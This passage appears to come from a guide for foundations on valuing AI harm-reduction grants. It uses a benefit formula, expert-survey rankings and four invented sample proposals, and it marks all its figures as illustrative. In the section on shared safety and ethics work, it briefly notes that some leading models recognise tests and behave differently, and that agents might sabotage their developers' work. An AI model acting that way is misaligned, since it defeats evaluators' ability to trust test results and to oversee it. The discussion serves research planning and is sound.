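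Reliability lies between the two. Making safeguards more reliable can reduce catastrophic risk, while making airline refunds more consistent does not. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 99.999%, the chance falls to about 1%. Reliability could also matter where many AI systems depend on one another, as in Kasirzadeh's account of errors that spread. But a more reliable agent is also more useful to a criminal, and more dangerous if its own goals are bad. The size reply is therefore much weaker against research that makes safeguards more reliable than against research that makes agents better at finishing whatever task they have.

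## A worked funding decision and the choice of projects

Suppose a research group asks a foundation for $2 million to stop chatbots inventing facts about money, such as tax deadlines and the rules for claiming benefits. All the figures in this example are illustrative, and none is an estimate of real harm. After talking to the group, the foundation's staff settle on these inputs:

- H = $100 million a year, the amount that such false answers cost people beyond what they would lose without chatbots;
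- a = 0.2, because the fix would reach a fifth of the relevant use;
- r = 0.1, because it would remove a tenth of the harm there;
- t₁ = 1 year, when the fix would take effect; and
- t₀ = 2.5 years, when the same fix would have come anyway.

If the harm stays level, the benefit is

B = a × r × H × (t₀ − t₁) = 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million × 1.5 = $3 million,

or $1.50 for every dollar of the grant. The fix prevents $2 million of harm a year for as long as the benefit window lasts. The grant also costs $2 million, so it pays for itself only if the fix arrives at least a year before it would have come anyway. The table shows what happens when the dates change and everything else stays the same.

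| Funded fix takes effect | Same fix comes anyway | Benefit window | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | $3 million | $1.50 |
| 1 year | 1.25 years | 3 months | $0.5 million | $0.25 |
| 3 years | 2.5 years | none | $0 | $0 |

These sums hold only if the research works. If it has only an even chance of working, the expected benefit in the top row falls to $1.5 million, which is less than the grant costs. To break even, the group needs at least a two in three chance of success.

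### The input that most needs checking

The foundation should check t₀ first, because a small error in it changes the estimated benefit the most. If H, a or r is 10% too high, the estimate is also about 10% too high. But if the fix would have come 10% sooner, after 2.25 years, the benefit falls by 17%, to $2.5 million. This effect grows as the two dates get closer. If t₀ were 1.25 years, a fix that came 10% sooner would halve the benefit.

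H could also be wrong by a factor of ten, enough to turn a good grant into a bad one. But a better estimate of H needs a study that might take as long as the grant, while a few calls to developers can reveal whether one is already testing a fix and whether the figure for a is realistic. H also matters less when the foundation is choosing between two proposals aimed at the same harm, because it multiplies both equally.

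### What else the money could do

A return of $1.50 per dollar is good only if the foundation has nothing better to fund. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $10,000. It would save 200 lives with the same $2 million. At $10 million per life, the round figure Jones uses, the benefit would be $2 billion. A foundation that can give to any cause should choose the charity. The hallucination grant makes more sense for money that donors have set aside for AI.

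Within an AI budget, the main alternative is work on catastrophic risk. At the same $10 million per life, $3 million is worth 0.3 lives. An equally costly grant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by

0.3 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000000004,

or about 4 in 100 billion. A more recent value of a life makes little difference. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, which lowers the break-even point to about 3 in 100 billion.

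A low threshold doesn't show that any particular grant meets it, though people who worry about catastrophe may think it settles the matter. A grant that lowered the risk by one in a million would exceed the threshold of about 4 in 100 billion roughly 27,000 times over, but the research might have no effect or even increase the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% without the grant, someone would have to observe more than a billion billion copies of the world to detect a difference as small as the threshold.

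An effect that nobody can measure can still be real, though, so being unable to measure the reduction in catastrophic risk doesn't show that present-harm work is the better choice. Better figures for the hallucination grant wouldn't settle the matter either. Even if its benefit were a hundred times larger, the break-even point would rise only to about 4 in a billion, which is still far too small to measure. The foundation has to judge from the plan and any early results whether the catastrophic-risk project has a believable way of reducing the risk at all. It may also be easier to decide once how much of the budget goes to each kind of work, and then compare present-harm proposals only with one another.

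### What makes a project worth funding

The formula for B also shows what to look for in a proposal on present-harm grounds.

A project that people can use soon has an early t₁, which favours putting known methods into use over inventing new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For sexual images of children and AI tools that "undress" people in photographs, it describes the science as fairly mature and the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. A foundation that wants to reduce harm this year may therefore do better to pay engineers to install an existing filter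 than researchers to design a new one.

Harms that the market ignores, such as wrong answers that users never discover, tend to have a late t₀. The reliability of business agents is a weaker candidate for funding. Bengio and colleagues list worries about reliability and security among the main reasons that organisations hesitate to use agents, so developers can expect to make money by fixing these problems.

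A project that works with many models, such as a separate program that checks answers, can reach a larger share of use, a.

Durable projects keep r from dropping when the next model comes out. Independent tests, incident reporting and tools that check outputs can outlast a single model, but they need upkeep. Developers may train on a public test until it stops measuring anything, and a checker may miss new kinds of errors. A proposal should therefore include the cost of new test questions and repairs.

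Few projects will have all of these features, but strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, incident reporting may take two years to set up, but it can still be worth funding if nobody else plans to set it up within ten years.

### What experts would fund

A funder can compare this list with what researchers recommend. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025, and they rated only areas they knew about. They scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average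 scores to get a "promise" score, and ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings.

| Area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge with scale | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
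| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
| Measuring uncertainty | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Defence against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Grounding models in verified information during pretraining | 66 | 2.60 | 3.75 | 4–5 |

The areas closest to hallucination and jailbreaks did poorly, but this is weak evidence against funding them on present-harm grounds. O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The harm in the worked example, at $100 million a year, would take a century to reach $10 billion. An area that prevents many small losses could therefore score low on importance even if it were the best way to help people now.

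With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little. If one of the four people who rated jailbreak defence had scored it one point higher on both questions, it would have risen from 51st to about 37th. The ranks for evaluation methods and agent monitoring deserve more trust, because more people rated them and their ratings mostly agreed.

The ranking also leaves out much of the work that people worried about present harm care about. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop all 20 areas in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because two or fewer people had rated each. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science. The missing areas include methods for auditing AI systems and for reducing harmful outputs, and their absence is not evidence of a low score.

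A newer exercise supports incident reporting. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Their paper, *AI Security Priorities*, ranks sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI testing and monitoring, and they disclose that several recommendations could help those businesses, though incident sharing isn't among their examples. The recommendation mainly covers reports of security threats, so the ranking supports a system for reporting jailbreaks more than one for reporting bad medical advice.

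### Work that serves both aims

A project that reduces both present harm and catastrophic risk is easier to justify, because the foundation doesn't have to decide which matters more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several problems that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics share, including poor benchmarks, results that nobody can reproduce, models that nobody can explain, weak governance and deliberate misuse.

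The most promising shared problem is how to tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to find common themes in the 163 papers that dealt seriously with the other field. About three quarters of the papers from each field discussed what evidence a claim about safety needs. Evaluation methods also had broad support in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, and Bengio and colleagues want benchmarks that better predict how reliable agents will be in real use. A method for predicting real failures from test results could help a hospital choose a chatbot and a government decide whether a powerful model is safe to release.

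Another possible project is to study how safeguards interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Reducing hallucination could have a similar effect. A model trained to abstain when it is unsure may decline more questions in Spanish than in English, so its answers become more accurate but Spanish speakers get less help. Few researchers seem to work across the two fields. None of the 59 papers that tried to connect them dealt with robustness against attacks and other disturbances, whereas about 20% of the papers that ignored the other field did.

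Agent monitoring looks like a good shared project too. A program that detects when an agent departs from its instructions could stop it from cancelling the wrong passenger's ticket, and might also catch an agent sabotaging its developer's work.

But one project can't always serve two fields that study the same topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that ethics researchers study benchmarks mostly to find unfair outcomes, while safety researchers study them to find weak performance, misuse and dangerous abilities. Someone testing a chatbot's medical advice can usually assume that it answers as it would for a patient, but someone testing for dangerous behaviour can't assume that the model is behaving as it normally would, because some leading models can recognise a test and behave differently. An applicant who promises both benefits should therefore show that the method works in both settings.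 Also, nobody independently checked the language model's list of themes in the study, and funding a theme that appears in many papers isn't necessarily a good use of money.

Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that managing today's harms teaches people how to manage larger ones before they arrive. Their example is AI-assisted hacking, where the next generation of attacks may resemble the present one. The argument is weaker for invented tax deadlines, because it is hard to see what a government would learn from them about a pandemic.

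### Four sample proposals

The four proposals below are invented, as are their costs and dates.

| Proposal | Cost | Takes effect | Same result comes anyway | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train an open-weight model on more verified facts | $2 million | 2 years | 1 year | Reject |
| Build a free checker for misused legal citations | $1 million | 9 months | 3 years | Fund |
| Run an independent test of medical advice | $2 million | 1 year | 5 years | Fund a first stage |
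| Set up an exchange for reports of AI-assisted scams | $1.5 million | 18 months | 4 years | Fund if developers join |

The proposal to train on more facts fails because larger models will know the same facts a year before the project finishes. That leaves no benefit window, so the benefit is zero. The group could propose a different plan, such as a cheap way to teach small models when to abstain, but the foundation would have to estimate new dates for it.

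**The citation checker** would open each real case that a draft cites, find the relevant passage and warn the user if the passage doesn't support the draft's point. Large law firms can pay for such a service, but most people whom courts have caught with invented material were representing themselves. Suppose misused citations cost $20 million a year, the checker reaches 15% of the relevant use and it prevents 30% of the harm there. It would then prevent $900,000 of harm a year, or about $2 million over 27 months, which is twice its cost.

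The checker would use a language model, so general progress would improve it for a while before making it unnecessary. The main danger is that people trust it too much and stop reading the cases they cite. The group should measure how many errors remain in the documents people file, as well as how many the checker catches.

For the medical test, researchers would ask chatbots the same question in many different wordings, keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. The test would work on every model, and developers have little reason to pay for one that could embarrass them. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues also rated health care as highly vulnerable to people relying too much on AI.

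H is the weak point, because the Oxford trial suggests that the extra harm from chatbots might be close to zero. A test also prevents no harm until a developer, hospital or regulator acts on the results. The foundation could start with $400,000 to follow people who ask a chatbot about real symptoms and a comparison group who don't use one. It would pay for the rest only if the chatbot users did worse, or if some group of them did, such as people asking in a second language.

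**The scam exchange.** AI companies would share reports of scams and the jailbreaks behind them, and banks would add figures on what victims lost. This would help people who have never used a chatbot. It would also cover some crime involving open-weight models, because a bank can see a fraudulent payment even when no AI company can see the conversation behind it. Bengio and colleagues think shared incident reporting is in every developer's interest, and compare it to rival aircraft makers pooling accident data. Companies could later use the same exchange to report more dangerous misuse.

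Companies may still refuse to take part, because the reports could embarrass them or help someone sue them. A company that joined alone would learn little from the exchange. The foundation could therefore spend $100,000 on an agreement about what to share and how to protect victims' privacy, and release the other $1.4 million once three large developers have signed.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count the whole harm as the benefit of the grant. In the worked example, false answers would cost people $150 million over the 18-month benefit window. An applicant who claimed all of it would promise $75 of benefit per dollar granted instead of $1.50. A funder can spot this mistake when a proposal gives a large figure for the harm but doesn't estimate how many people the fix will reach or how much of the harm it will remove.

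Applicants may also take credit for general progress. Suppose the share of answers containing a false fact falls from 10% to 4% in chatbots that use the fix, and from 10% to 5% in similar chatbots that don't. The fix accounts for only one of the six percentage points of improvement. A report that compares results before and after the grant, without a comparison group, probably contains this mistake.

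Some applicants describe work as a response to present harm when they chose it for other reasons. A company might say this about research that mainly makes its product more capable. A team might call its project hallucination research to suit a funder, when it wants to study how models store facts because it hopes this will help control future systems. Such work may deserve money, but the foundation should judge it by its real purpose. One sign of a different purpose is that the plan would stay the same if the harm disappeared. Another is that the applicants have no contact with the people they say they will help and intend to report only benchmark scores.

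The same can happen with catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues warn against safetywashing in research on supervising very capable AI systems, because developers could use the results to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably.

A project can also continue long after it stops being useful. The usual sign is a renewal application whose only argument is that the harm still exists, which will nearly always be true. The foundation should agree on an end date before it pays anything. In the worked example, that date is two and a half years after the grant begins, or sooner if a developer releases an equally good fix. Tests and incident reports have no natural end, so the foundation could instead stop paying for them when no developer, buyer or regulator has used them for a year.

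### What to review after a year

A review should replace the guesses in the formula with measurements. For the hallucination grant, the foundation could ask for:

- the share of relevant conversations in which the fix is running, which is more informative than the number of downloads;
- error rates with and without the fix, for the same model and in the same month;
- what happened to a sample of people who received wrong answers, including whether they lost any money;
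- the error rate of the newest free chatbots that don't use the fix, to see whether t₀ has moved;
- results on a model that came out after the grant began, to see whether the fix carries over; and
- side effects, such as slower answers, false warnings or more refusals, in each language that users speak.

The foundation should also check that the review covers enough answers to detect the fix's effect. Suppose 6% of answers are wrong without the fix, and the fix removes a tenth of the errors, which leaves 5.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the group needs to check about 23,000 answers with the fix and as many without it. If the fix removes half the errors, about 750 of each are enough. A review of 300 answers could easily miss the benefit of a working fix, so the budget should cover checking enough answers.

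The foundation can then recalculate the benefit, ignoring the money it has already spent. Suppose that after a year the project is six months late, and a developer expects to release its own fix in another year. The benefit window has shrunk from 18 months to six, and the benefit from $3 million to $1 million. The foundation should let the project finish if it has $500,000 left to pay, but stop if it has $1.2 million left to pay.
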